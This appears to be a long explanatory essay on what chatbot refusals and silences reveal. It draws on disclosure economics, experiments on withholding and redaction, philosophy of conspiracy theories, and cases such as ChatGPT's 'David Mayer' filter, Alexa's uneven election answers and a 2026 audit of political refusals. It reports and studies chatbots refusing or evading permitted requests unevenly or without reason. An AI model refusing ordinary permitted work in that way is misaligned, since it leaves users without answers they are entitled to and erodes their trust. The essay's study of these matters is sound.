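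Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studies a market in which investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the less firms withhold. For chatbots, the equivalent would be a way for outsiders to learn what a model can answer when no rule stops it. The audit by Dai and colleagues did this for one narrow task by supplying the text itself.

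Silence can even be a good sign. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, analyse firms that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose bad news. In their model, this threat leads firms to disclose less good news. It also gives them a strong reason to report bad news promptly, so investors who hear nothing may take comfort. Developers don't generally face lawsuits for failing to announce that a chatbot favours someone, so users can't take the same comfort from their silence.

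Announcing good news can also look suspicious. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) shows that when listeners have some information of their own, the weakest of those with good news are the most eager to announce it. An announcement can make a person look mediocre, so a strong candidate may prefer to say nothing. A company that repeatedly declared its chatbot free of political influence might run into this problem. Harbaugh and To find that it can help if a third party discloses the news, or if a rule requires the person who has it to disclose it.

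### What people infer from silence in experiments

These models assume that listeners reason carefully, but experiments suggest that many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the disclosure argument in a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and decided whether to disclose it to another player, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, to find out whether mistaken beliefs explained their choices.

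Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers should have treated silence as a sign of bad news, but many were not skeptical enough in either their actions or their stated beliefs. Senders with bad news were therefore right to expect to benefit from withholding it.

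Receivers showed this lack of skepticism when they did not get repeated feedback, and chatbot users usually don't get such feedback either. A player in a laboratory can learn after each round what the sender was hiding, but someone who gets a refusal seldom finds out what the answer would have been, or whether there was one. She therefore has few chances to learn whether she is too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

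Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, by John, Barasz and Norton, reports seven experiments on people who decline to answer personal questions. In the first, described in the Los Angeles Times article *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016), 126 participants chose between two possible dates based on their answers to a questionnaire. One had ticked "frequently" for questions such as whether they had ever neglected to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease, and the other had ticked "Choose not to answer". Although the second person could be no worse than the first, 64% of participants preferred the one who had confessed.

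In another experiment, participants chose which of two candidates to hire. The application form had a question about the lowest grade each candidate had ever received on a final exam. One candidate admitted to an F, the other declined to answer, and 89% of participants hired the candidate with the F. They judged the silent candidate less trustworthy, even though they estimated that candidate's grade to be higher. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John said she had at first expected people to assume the worst about the missing information, but repeatedly found that this did not explain the effect.

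The judgement also affected how people handled real money. In a trust game, one player received $5 and could pass any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount passed, and the partner decided how much to send back. Players who learned that their partner had declined to answer questions passed less than those whose partner had answered, and so got less back.

By Grossman's reasoning, the hiring participants should have assumed that the silent candidate also had an F. They guessed higher, showing the same leniency about hidden facts that Jin and colleagues found. Their guess wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some people with decent grades dislike being asked. The two lines of research are compatible, because people can apparently be too generous about what someone is hiding and still judge that person harshly for hiding it. A user who gets a bare refusal might therefore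 distrust a chatbot without any particular idea of what it is concealing. That distrust is hard to correct with facts because it doesn't depend on a specific belief about what is hidden.

People can make allowance for a silence they know is accidental. John and colleagues added a third kind of person, who seemed to have answered every question but some of whose answers were missing because of a supposed computer glitch. Participants were most interested in dating the person whose answers they could see, less interested in the one affected by the glitch, and least interested in the one who had refused to answer. A chatbot's user, unlike these participants, rarely knows which gaps are accidental, so she may well judge them as harshly as deliberate ones.

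According to the Harvard Gazette interview, the penalty arises when people expect an answer, for example when they have asked a direct question and can see that the other person has opted out. A candidate whom nobody asks about drugs isn't penalized for keeping quiet, at least in the short run, because the interviewer doesn't notice. Chatbot users nearly always ask direct questions, so open refusals incur the full penalty.

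People are also bad at predicting the penalty for not answering. The researchers asked some participants to imagine that they occasionally smoked marijuana and had to answer "Have you ever done drugs?" on a job application. The Los Angeles Times reports that 70% chose not to answer, although participants playing the employer preferred applicants who admitted using drugs. John suspects that people misjudge this because a shocking confession gets an immediate reaction, while the loss of trust that follows a silence is invisible. Developers may make a similar mistake, because a harmful answer makes headlines, but a user who decides that a chatbot is untrustworthy probably doesn't tell them.

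All of this evidence is about people, who choose whether to answer. It may not fully apply to a machine, or to a company that communicates through one. Experiments with blacked-out documents are closer to that situation.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments often keep a secret without lying by refusing to say whether there is one. The phrase "we can neither confirm nor deny" is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used on a secret mission in the 1970s. The response avoids revealing a secret only if the speaker also gives it when there is nothing to hide.

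Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that a chatbot has confidential instructions. She asks, and it gives the Glomar reply, neither confirming nor denying that it has any. If the chatbot always gives that reply, whether or not it has such instructions, then by Bayes' rule her estimate should stay at 2%. If it always gives the reply when it has them but only one time in ten when it doesn't, her estimate should rise to about 17%.

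That consistency is hard to keep up. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky (2018) imagines having spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from federal agents. If a friend asks what he did, he could say that he can't confirm or deny anything. But unless he also says this after every ordinary evening at home, his friend could infer that he is hiding something. He would have to give the same reply on every other subject on which he might one day have a secret, which would leave him unable to answer anything. Federal agents would also not know about his policy and would probably find the reply suspicious.

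Yudkowsky thinks the method works for narrow questions where everyone expects secrecy. A navy can decline to say whether a particular submarine carries nuclear weapons, and most listeners will understand that it gives the same answer about all of its submarines.

A chatbot is in some ways better placed than a person to follow such a policy. The chatbot of the bank in the earlier example has a confidential instruction about a merger. If it answers every question about corporate plans with "I don't discuss the bank's corporate plans", from its first day and whether or not a merger is pending, the customer learns nothing about the merger. If the bank introduces the rule a week before the announcement, anyone who asked in the spring and got a chatty answer can work out what has changed. A consistent rule also leaves harmless questions unanswered, such as whether a new branch will open.

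Language models also vary in their responses. A model that gave its Glomar reply only three times out of four would reveal something the rest of the time. A filter that supplies a fixed text would be more reliable.

Even a consistent Glomar reply leaves the user not knowing whether there are hidden instructions. That is better than a false denial, but it also means she can't find out when there are none. The speaker also can't count on much credit for discretion. *Meta-Honesty* quotes the abstract of *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments on well-meant deception with 3,883 participants. Speakers often thought leaving something out was more ethical than telling a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite.

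### What happens when thousands of people look for refusals

So far the user has asked one question and received one refusal. Online, people search for refusals and share the ones they find, which changes what can be inferred from a refusal.

Suppose users try 10,000 different names on a chatbot whose output filter blocks one name in a thousand by mistake. They will find about ten names that the chatbot seems unable to write, although nobody meant to hide anyone. They will post those ten but not the 9,990 that worked. Someone who sees only the posts might reasonably wonder what the ten people have in common, and she will probably find a connection if she looks for one.

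If one person chose a single name in advance and found it blocked, that would be striking, because a mistake would cause this only once in a thousand tries. With 10,000 tries, the chance that mistakes alone block at least one name is above 99.99%. Someone is then almost certain to find a blocked name whether or not the company keeps a secret list, so finding one is no evidence that the list exists.

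It does give people a reason to check the particular names. Suppose the company has deliberately blocked two of the 10,000. The search will turn up about 12 names, two blocked deliberately and ten by accident. Before the search, any given name had a one in 5,000 chance of being deliberately blocked. Once the search shows that a name is blocked, that chance rises to about one in six, which is far too low to justify an accusation but high enough to make the 12 names worth checking.

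Trying a blocked name again will rule out intermittent glitches, but not a mistake built into the filter, which will block the name every time. Comparing the blocked name with similar names under the same conditions, as a paired test does systematically, helps more. People who share these discoveries could also make them much easier to interpret by saying how many names they tried.

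## Conspiratorial distrust and warranted suspicion

People react differently to an unexplained refusal, and not all of them become suspicious. Suppose four people ask a chatbot to list a senator's largest donors, and it refuses each of them without giving a reason. Anna is annoyed because she needs the list today. Ben decides that the chatbot is bad at politics and looks elsewhere. Carla thinks it possible but unlikely that the company is protecting the senator, and she asks the same question about a few other senators. Dan is certain that the company is protecting this senator, and he remains certain after learning that the chatbot refuses the question about every senator.

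Anna has no theory about why the chatbot refused, and Ben blames a poor product rather than a hidden motive. Both may stop using the chatbot, so a fall in use or in trust ratings doesn't show that people suspect anything. Carla's reaction is warranted suspicion, which means suspecting hidden steering in proportion to the evidence. Dan's is conspiratorial distrust, which means believing more firmly than the evidence supports that hidden actors steer a system against its users.

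Carla and Dan suspect the same thing, but they differ in how confident they are and how they respond to new evidence. If the chatbot won't name any senator's donors, that counts against the idea that it is protecting one senator in particular, but Dan ignores this. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Keeley (1999) separates whether a theory is true from whether people have good reason to believe it yet. Dan's theory could still turn out to be true, but he doesn't yet have good reason to believe it.

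People can also be too trusting. Someone who assumed that no company would ever shield a politician would be misjudging the evidence as badly as Dan. Strong suspicion can also fit the evidence, as it does with political censorship in DeepSeek's model.

### Facts that the official account leaves out

Keeley defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event that gives a significant role to a small group acting in secret. By this definition, some conspiracy theories are true. Conspiracy theories rely mainly on what he calls errant data, which come in two kinds. Unaccounted-for data are facts that the official account doesn't explain, and contradictory data are claims that would conflict with it if true.

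Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, for which a jury convicted Timothy McVeigh. Early news reports suggested that a federal agency had received a warning, and Keeley notes that nobody ever explained those reports, which makes them unaccounted-for data. McVeigh's drive away from the scene in a car without licence plates is a contradictory datum, because it is hard to reconcile with the official picture of a capable ringleader.

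Chatbot refusals provide both unaccounted-for and contradictory data. If a company says that its model refuses only dangerous or illegal requests, that explanation doesn't account for a bare refusal of a harmless question. GPT-4.1 repeated articles longer than the Uyghur article, which contradicts its excuse about that article.

A theory of secret steering can explain both the ordinary answers and the odd refusals, while the company's account explains only the ordinary answers. Keeley thinks conspiracy theories are attractive because they seem to explain more in this way. He also thinks this misleads people, because errant data alone are not a serious problem for an account. Some reports and observations are wrong, so even the best possible theory wouldn't fit all the available data.

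With chatbots, odd facts also arise because the models themselves behave erratically. Stray refusals count against the claim "Our model refuses only what is dangerous", so a better account is "We try to make it refuse only what is dangerous, and we often fail", which predicts them. But "it was an accident of training" can excuse any refusal, just as "they are hiding something" can explain any. The accident theory is worth believing only if it rules something out. For instance, it suggests that mistaken refusals should not consistently spare one party from embarrassment.

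1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) points out that conspiracy theories rarely explain more than their rivals, because there tend to be facts they can't account for. To defend the steering theory, Dan would need to explain why a company protecting the senator would let the same chatbot readily discuss the senator's scandals.

Keeley defends conspiracy theorists against the common complaint that nothing could ever disprove their theories. A physicist can assume that particles are not trying to avoid detection, but someone investigating a conspiracy is up against people who may be planting false evidence. Richard Nixon and Oliver North, the officer at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, both obstructed investigators, and anyone who had stopped suspecting them at the first contrary evidence might never have found them out. So Carla isn't being unreasonable if she gives little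 weight to a company's denial, since she would expect one whether or not the company was hiding something.

According to Keeley, the theory goes wrong because it has to keep growing. In the Oklahoma City case, the supposed plot began with a few agents of one bureau. When the FBI investigated and reported no such plot, believers had to include the FBI, and then the journalists who had failed to expose it. Every failure to find evidence adds more people who must be lying, which makes the theory less believable. The believer also loses sources that she needs for everything else she knows. Dan would be reasoning the same way if he decided that the company was paying the outside auditors who found nothing, and then that it was also paying the newspapers that reported the audit.

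This test works better on an old suspicion than on a new one. Keeley's theorists have to claim that whole agencies are involved, but a hidden instruction to a chatbot could be one sentence long, known to only a handful of employees, and still affect millions of conversations. Because so few people would need to take part, the initial suspicion is easier to take seriously than most of the plots philosophers discuss. The same reasoning doesn't support the enlarged version, in which auditors and reporters also help with the concealment.

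### Judging such theories one by one or as a class

Keeley had hoped to find features that distinguish the conspiracy theories nobody should believe. He lists several, such as a villainous motive, a well-guarded secret and a reliance on errant data, but concedes that Watergate and Iran-Contra have all of them. One of the six conspiracy theories that open his article is that the US National Security Agency monitors and records all transatlantic communications. Edward Snowden later revealed secret mass surveillance by the agency, which was close to what the theory claimed, though not all of it.

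Particularists conclude that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Pigden (2007), in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, argues that everyone who knows any history believes dozens of conspiracy theories, if the term just means a theory about a secret plan. Coups and most political murders need secret planning, and Adam Smith thought that traders seldom met without plotting to raise prices. A policy of dismissing such theories would require people to disbelieve much of history, and it would protect the guilty. Pigden's example is Tony Blair, who dismissed as "conspiracy theories" an allegation, supported by a leaked memo, that George W. Bush had discussed bombing the broadcaster al-Jazeera. By the same reasoning, an AI company that calls a complaint about its chatbot a conspiracy theory has not answered the complaint.

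Pigden also rejects Keeley's test. He doubts that people should always refuse to believe a theory that implies widespread lying, and he denies that many conspiracy theories imply that much lying. The second objection is stronger for chatbots, because the simplest suspicions about them require very few people to lie.

Dentith, also a particularist, accepts in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) that some features of a conspiracy theory are warning signs. The theory may be fantastical, may have persisted for years without gaining evidence, or may repeat an old story that has failed before. It may also describe a plot that one of the plotters should have exposed by now, because talking would bring large rewards and few drawbacks. Any one of these signs justifies only a "weak" suspicion, which is a reason to put the theory low on the list of things to investigate. A "strong" suspicion usually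 requires an investigation, although Dentith allows that several warning signs together might be enough.

Dentith also notes that calling a theory "unwarranted" can mean either that there isn't yet enough evidence for it or that the evidence shows it to be false. Many journalists probably thought in 1972 that the first Watergate stories were poorly supported, and at that stage they may have been. When a user infers a plot from a single refusal, her theory is nearly always unwarranted only in the first sense, so telling her it is false would usually claim more than anyone knows.

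Other philosophers, known as generalists, distrust conspiracy theories as a class. Cassam (2023), in *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, uses the term more narrowly, for theories that are speculative, contrary to accepted opinion, convoluted, amateurish and "self-sealing" (believers reinterpret any counterevidence as the work of the conspirators). He contrasts amateurs who infer connections from a distance with the two professional reporters who uncovered Watergate through a well-placed source. He adds that treating every theory as a possible explanation can miss its purpose. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery presented as the record of a Jewish plan for world domination, was meant to incite violence against Jews. It explains no event, and Cassam sees nothing in it to weigh on its merits.

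Generalists and particularists disagree less than they seem to. Cassam himself says that someone can begin with distrust and still examine individual theories. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup argue that the usual dispute is merely verbal, because each side is right given what it means by "conspiracy theory", though they also defend a version that they consider substantial. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, want philosophers to drop both labels.

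The main question left for a chatbot user is how probable concealment was before the refusal, which is the prior probability in Bayes' rule. Pigden's examples suggest that it shouldn't be close to zero, especially for ordinary motives such as avoiding a lawsuit or obeying a censor. Cassam's suggest that it should be very low for elaborate plots, and lower still if the plot has a familiar scapegoat. Cassam's complaint about amateurs is weaker here than for the Kennedy assassination, because ordinary users see the refusals themselves and have often found the odd ones first, even if they are less good at explaining them. The self-sealing test seems the most useful of Cassam's five, because it is the one that Dan fails and Carla passes.

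How suspicious a person should be also depends on what she is going to do about it. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, compares suspicion to a smoke detector. A good detector gives some false alarms, because a missed fire is much worse than an interrupted night, but nobody wants one that goes off every night. Carla's check takes her a minute, so a slight suspicion is reason enough to make it. Publicly accusing a company can do real damage, so it requires far better evidence.

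### Black bars that covered nothing

The closest experimental evidence on how people interpret a visible gap concerns government documents. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, which exploded shortly after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion. A persistent rival theory, also on Keeley's list of six, is that the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down and the government covered it up.

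In the first study, in spring 2014, 2,524 people recruited online read a short, balanced account of the dispute. Two groups then read three official documents that supported the fuel-tank explanation: a radio transcript, a summary of radar evidence and the investigators' conclusions. Both groups saw the same words, but in one group's copies the researchers had placed black bars over blank spaces to make it look as if the government had censored the text. A control group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook instead.

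Everyone then rated five statements, such as "The government is covering up the true cause", on a scale from 1 to 6. Higher averages meant more belief in the conspiracy, and the researchers counted anyone above the midpoint of 3.5 as a believer. The second study, with 2,515 new participants in August 2015, repeated the procedure, except that the people shown the black bars had first read a note in which the government said the missing details would threaten aviation safety and national security.

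| What people read | Study 1: average belief | Study 1: believers | Study 2: average belief | Study 2: believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without black bars | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| The same documents with black bars | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 (with a stated reason) | 24% |

In Study 1, the unredacted documents lowered belief in the conspiracy, and redactions undid most of that effect. Belief among people who read the redacted documents was not reliably different from belief in the control group, who read about pastry. The two document groups spent almost the same time reading (285 and 287 seconds), so the redactions don't seem to have made people read less. The effect was largest on the statements about a cover-up and government involvement.

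The redactions stopped good evidence from reassuring people, but did not make them more suspicious than they would have been without any documents. This matters for anyone who releases information to settle a rumour.

Nyhan and colleagues had expected the bars to work mainly on people who already leaned towards conspiracy theories. They measured this leaning with two statements, including one that a small and secretive group decides much of what happens in the world. People with a strong leaning believed more in the Flight 800 conspiracy whatever they read, but the bars did not reliably affect them more than others. In Study 1, the gap in belief between documents with and without the bars was about 0.14 points for people with a strong leaning and 0.28 for everyone else. In Study 2, the gaps were about 0.17 and 0.06. The direction of the difference between the groups reversed from one study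 to the next, and it was not statistically significant in either. These results don't support an institution that blames the reaction to its secrecy on a paranoid minority.

The stated reason in Study 2 did not remove the gap between redacted and unredacted documents. Nyhan and colleagues found that the redacted documents now lowered belief significantly compared with the recipes, but only by about half as much as the unredacted ones. The studies don't establish that the reason caused this improvement, because everyone in Study 2 who saw redactions also saw a reason for them. The only comparison is with different people more than a year earlier, and the gaps in the two studies (0.20 and 0.15) are too similar to tell apart.

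The readers of the barred documents were not necessarily being irrational. They had no way of knowing that the bars covered nothing, and a document with missing parts is weaker evidence than a complete one because the missing parts might change its meaning. On average, they still rated the conspiracy between "somewhat" and "slightly" unlikely. Most of them look more like Carla than Dan.

Even the "believers" may not have held their beliefs firmly. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a study of how to weaken conspiracy beliefs, warns that agreeing with a conspiracy theory in a survey doesn't show that a person is heavily invested in it or will act on it.

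The results probably apply best to a chatbot answer that openly marks an omission, since such an answer, like a partly redacted document, combines real information with a visible gap. They apply less to a flat refusal, which contains no reassuring evidence, and neither study included a fully blacked-out page. Readers of a censored document also know that an official chose what to cover, while a chatbot's refusal may not reflect any person's decision. Flight 800 was also already the subject of a conspiracy theory, and most refused questions are not.

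Other differences could make the effect stronger for chatbots. Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions, which hide text that readers want, to have a larger effect than their fake ones, and they expect news stories about redactions to intensify the reaction. A widely shared screenshot of a refusal is a kind of news story about a redaction. The effect is therefore most likely when a chatbot refuses a question about a subject that people already argue about, but we can't estimate its size from a study of a plane crash.

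It would be a mistake for developers to conclude from this that they should hide omissions, because when the missing part matters, the more suspicious readers are more accurate. If visible gaps cancel reassurance, an agency could delete the sensitive lines, close up the spaces and hope for the lower scores of the clean version. A chatbot does something similar when it answers only part of a request without saying so.

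### The name that ChatGPT could not write

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that it could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes the chatbot starting an answer, erasing it partway through and showing the message "I'm unable to produce a response", after which the conversation ended. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported concerns that technology companies were using their platforms to censor information.

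The error message gave no reason, and it wasn't obvious who David Mayer was. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* counted five threads on the Reddit forum r/conspiracy. Many people there suggested the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir of the banking family. The Rothschilds have long been the subject of antisemitic conspiracy theories, so people were explaining a new error message with a familiar story, a clear example of what Dentith calls a recurrent narrative.

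The theory that ChatGPT was hiding David de Rothschild fitted the evidence badly, because it readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild". Rothschild told the Guardian that he hadn't asked for his name to be removed. Another possible explanation involved a different David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the professor's name as an alias, and the mix-up disrupted his travel and blocked payments until his death in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether that history was related to the error.

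OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Later it said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it fixed the problem. When the New York Times asked ChatGPT about the episode, it replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and that it could normally mention any name unless something harmful or private was involved. But it still couldn't write several other names. ChatGPT's reply was very weak evidence of what had happened, because a model may have no information about a filter that sits outside it.

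The other names were harder to put down to a mistake. After the fix, Entrepreneur, a business magazine, still got errors for five people:

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely linked him to bribery.
- Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. He told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that nobody had contacted him.
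- Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted.
- Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said that he hadn't asked for any such block.
- David Faber is a television news anchor, and reporters found no reason for his inclusion.

A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cited work by both Turley and Zittrain. To check whether this explained the errors, 404 Media tried the names of other writers whose work the lawsuit cited. None of them produced an error, which makes the lawsuit a less likely cause.

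Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, argued that OpenAI had created the filter in April 2023, after its dispute with Hood, to stop ChatGPT from making up false claims about people. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that his reporting contained little more than other people's speculation, and Edwards defended it in the comments. OpenAI's statement about a mistake covered only one name. A spokesman said the company didn't comment on individual cases, so OpenAI left the other names on the list unexplained.

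Some people took even that refusal to comment as evidence. In the forum discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, one commenter argued that OpenAI had in effect confirmed a privacy request by admitting that it had a tool for hiding names and then declining to say whether a request was behind this one. This again shows the weakness of an inconsistent Glomar response, but the commenter's conclusion is too strong, because the tool could have flagged the name by mistake without anyone asking.

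When ChatGPT returned an unexplained error instead of the name "David Mayer", some users suspected that OpenAI was deliberately hiding certain names, probably to avoid legal or privacy trouble. They had good reasons, because the same error appeared for several people, some of whom had publicly complained about ChatGPT, and OpenAI confirmed that it had a tool for withholding names. Other users thought OpenAI was shielding the Rothschilds, but their only evidence was the error message and a familiar conspiracy theory. The block on "David Mayer" may have been an error, but OpenAI had built the filter deliberately, so the users who suspected concealment were not simply mistaken.

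### Hidden demotion and what a survey can measure

Arguments about secret intervention are older than chatbots. Many social media users believe in "shadowbanning", in which a platform shows a person's posts to fewer people without telling her. A writer whose audience suddenly halves may suspect it, but a dull post or a change in the ranking of everyone's posts would look the same to her. Her suspicion has some basis, because platforms do demote some material. But she has less evidence than a chatbot user, who at least sees a refusal, because she can't tell how many people would otherwise have read the post.

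A platform's denial may not help a user who suspects she has been shadowbanned, because the word is vague. The platform might mean that it never makes posts completely invisible, while she is asking whether it has pushed hers down the page. She could then reasonably feel deceived, even though both were using the word correctly.

Vague wording causes similar trouble in opinion surveys. If a pollster asked whether chatbots hide things from their users, Carla and Dan would both say yes. Ben might too, and correctly, if he had read that chatbots leave out dangerous instructions. A large majority for "yes" would therefore not show widespread conspiratorial distrust. Asking whether chatbots favour one political side has the same weakness, since a person can think a model picked up a slant from its training text without thinking anybody planned it. A useful survey would also ask who people think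 is responsible, how sure they are and what would change their minds. It would report unsure answers separately, so that doubt is not counted as belief. Cassam cites a 2021 poll in which 17% of Americans endorsed the central claims of QAnon, a theory about a secret cabal of child abusers, while another 37% were unsure whether those claims were completely false.

The street epistemologist study shows that people who give similar answers can differ in how firmly they hold their beliefs. It recruited people who rated a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 on a 0-to-10 agreement scale and had them reflect on their reasons or their doubts, some of them in conversation with a chatbot. Their belief weakened on average, but not among those most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere.

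Reflection also weakened belief in ordinary statements, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, by about as much. The method makes people less sure of what they think, whether or not they are right. It probably wouldn't weaken Dan's suspicion, but it might well weaken Carla's, which was already in proportion to her evidence, and so make her less accurate.

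## Uneven refusals and what they can show

Carla, who asked the chatbot about several senators instead of one, was checking for uneven refusals. Refusals are uneven when a system treats two requests differently even though the only difference between them is irrelevant under its stated rule. Suppose the chatbot declines to list one senator's donors because it "doesn't discuss politicians' finances", and then lists another's. The rule covers both senators, so it can't explain the difference. If the chatbot had said that it doesn't discuss people on trial, and only the first senator was on trial, the same two replies would have been consistent.

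A chatbot can be unfair without being uneven. If it announced that it would never criticise one party, and never did, it would be unfair but would be following its stated rule. When a chatbot refuses without stating a rule, the user has to compare the refusal with whatever the developer has published about when its models refuse.

Refusals can differ between subjects, over time, or between repeated tries of the same request. Differences between subjects, such as two senators or two countries, are the usual reason people suspect favouritism. If a chatbot stops answering a question it answered last week, that suggests somebody changed something. Differences between tries come mostly from chance, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A tester has to measure the effect of chance first, because it can look like favouritism or a change of policy.

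### Why one pair of screenshots proves little

Suppose a chatbot refuses requests to list a senator's donors 20% of the time, whichever party the senator belongs to. A user asks once about a Democrat and once about a Republican. The chance that the chatbot refuses only the question about the Democrat is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, and the reverse is equally likely. So in 32% of such pairs, the user gets one refusal and one answer, even though the chatbot treats the parties the same.

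In half of these mismatched pairs the chatbot seems to protect Democrats, and in the other half Republicans. People tend to post the ones that annoy them, so each side can soon collect screenshots that seem to prove its case. Someone who tries ten pairs has about an 83% chance of getting at least one in which the chatbot seems to protect the party she dislikes.

A mismatched pair is still some evidence of bias. If the chatbot protected Democrats by refusing 60% of questions about them and only 10% of questions about Republicans, it would produce that mismatch in 54% of pairs, about 3.4 times the 16% expected by chance. That is a reason to look further, but the evidence is much weaker than it feels to the person with the screenshots. A mismatch would be stronger evidence if the chatbot rarely refused. At a refusal rate of 1%, only about 2% of pairs would mismatch by chance in either direction,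 but a screenshot doesn't show the refusal rate.

### What a paired test adds

In a paired test, the tester writes one request, changes only the detail being tested, and sends each version many times. She starts a new conversation each time so that earlier messages can't affect the reply. She alternates between the versions so that any change to the software during the test affects both. She decides in advance what counts as a refusal, because otherwise her expectations might affect how she classifies ambiguous replies.

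The number of tries matters a great deal. Suppose the true refusal rates are 14% for one subject and 34% for another. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the gap that a tester observes:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of requests about each subject. With ten requests per subject, the standard error is about 19 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is about one standard error. If the true rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. With 100 requests per subject, the standard error falls to about 6 points. The same gap is then more than three standard errors, and chance would produce it less than once in a thousand tests. Detecting a gap half the size takes about four times as many requests.

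A tester can also compare the requests pair by pair. Suppose she asks the same question about both candidates in each of 100 elections, and the chatbot treats the two differently in 32 of them. If it has no preference between the parties, it should favor each party in about 16 of those. A split as uneven as 26 to 6 would be as surprising as getting one from 32 tosses of a fair coin, which happens less than once in a thousand tries.

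Repeating the requests doesn't help if they aren't properly matched. Two senators may differ in more than their party. For example, one may have been in a scandal that makes the model cautious. Testing many senators from each party reduces this problem, but no amount of testing of this kind will show why a difference exists.

### Alexa on Trump and Harris

In September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, videos spread of users asking Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, why they should vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. When asked about Trump, Alexa replied that it couldn't provide content promoting a particular party or candidate, but when asked about Harris, it gave reasons to vote for her.

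The candidate's name should have made no difference under Alexa's own rule. Critics inferred that Amazon was favouring Harris. Amazon called the answers an error and quickly corrected them. Its response confirmed that Alexa had treated the candidates differently but did not explain why.

According to press reports at the time, Amazon explained that its staff had written fixed replies to override Alexa's usual answers to such questions about Trump and Joe Biden. They hadn't written one for Harris, who had only recently replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate.

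If that is right, Alexa would have refused nearly every such question about Trump and almost none about Harris. Repeating a paired test a thousand times would have confirmed the difference but not revealed Amazon's motive. A tester would have learned more by also asking about Biden. If Amazon favoured Democrats in general, Alexa should have promoted him too, but if the company's explanation was correct, Alexa should have refused to. A good test includes subjects for which the competing explanations lead to different predictions.

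The explanation is plausible because the Democrats changed candidates so late, but it comes from Amazon itself. Even if the cause was an oversight, people who asked Alexa before the correction heard arguments for only one candidate.

### A test of political criticism in ten countries

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a much larger test. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and its funding comes from a trust that Meta paid into. The test included one of Meta's models, but the company had no role in the research.

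In March 2026 the researchers sent requests about ten countries or territories to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The restrictive group (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforces laws against criticising those in power. The permissive group (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) has no such laws or rarely enforces them. The requests about each place covered four targets: an office such as "the King", a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

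Two of the seven requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing the target. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The researchers sent each request five times and, after some technical failures, had 13,524 responses. They counted some evasive responses as refusals, such as a "critical" flyer that praised its target.

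| Type of request | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

The models were more than twice as likely to refuse requests for critical material about the restrictive group. Each group contains only five places, and repeated tries of the same request may add little evidence. Treating every request as independent, with up to 2,000 per group, would put the gap at about 15 standard errors and greatly overstate the certainty.

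After accounting for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by answers) were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The raw percentages imply a factor of about three. The estimate is higher because it compares requests to the same model, while the percentages mix models that never refuse with models that often do.

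The Oversight Board found no significant difference in how often the models refused to give opinions, but the opinions differed. Models were more likely to say that the user should support a government in the permissive group, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against one in the restrictive group. Of 232 answers advising against protest in the restrictive group, 57% mentioned risk in their explanations, compared with 12% of 145 for the permissive group.

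### Which models refused, and what they said

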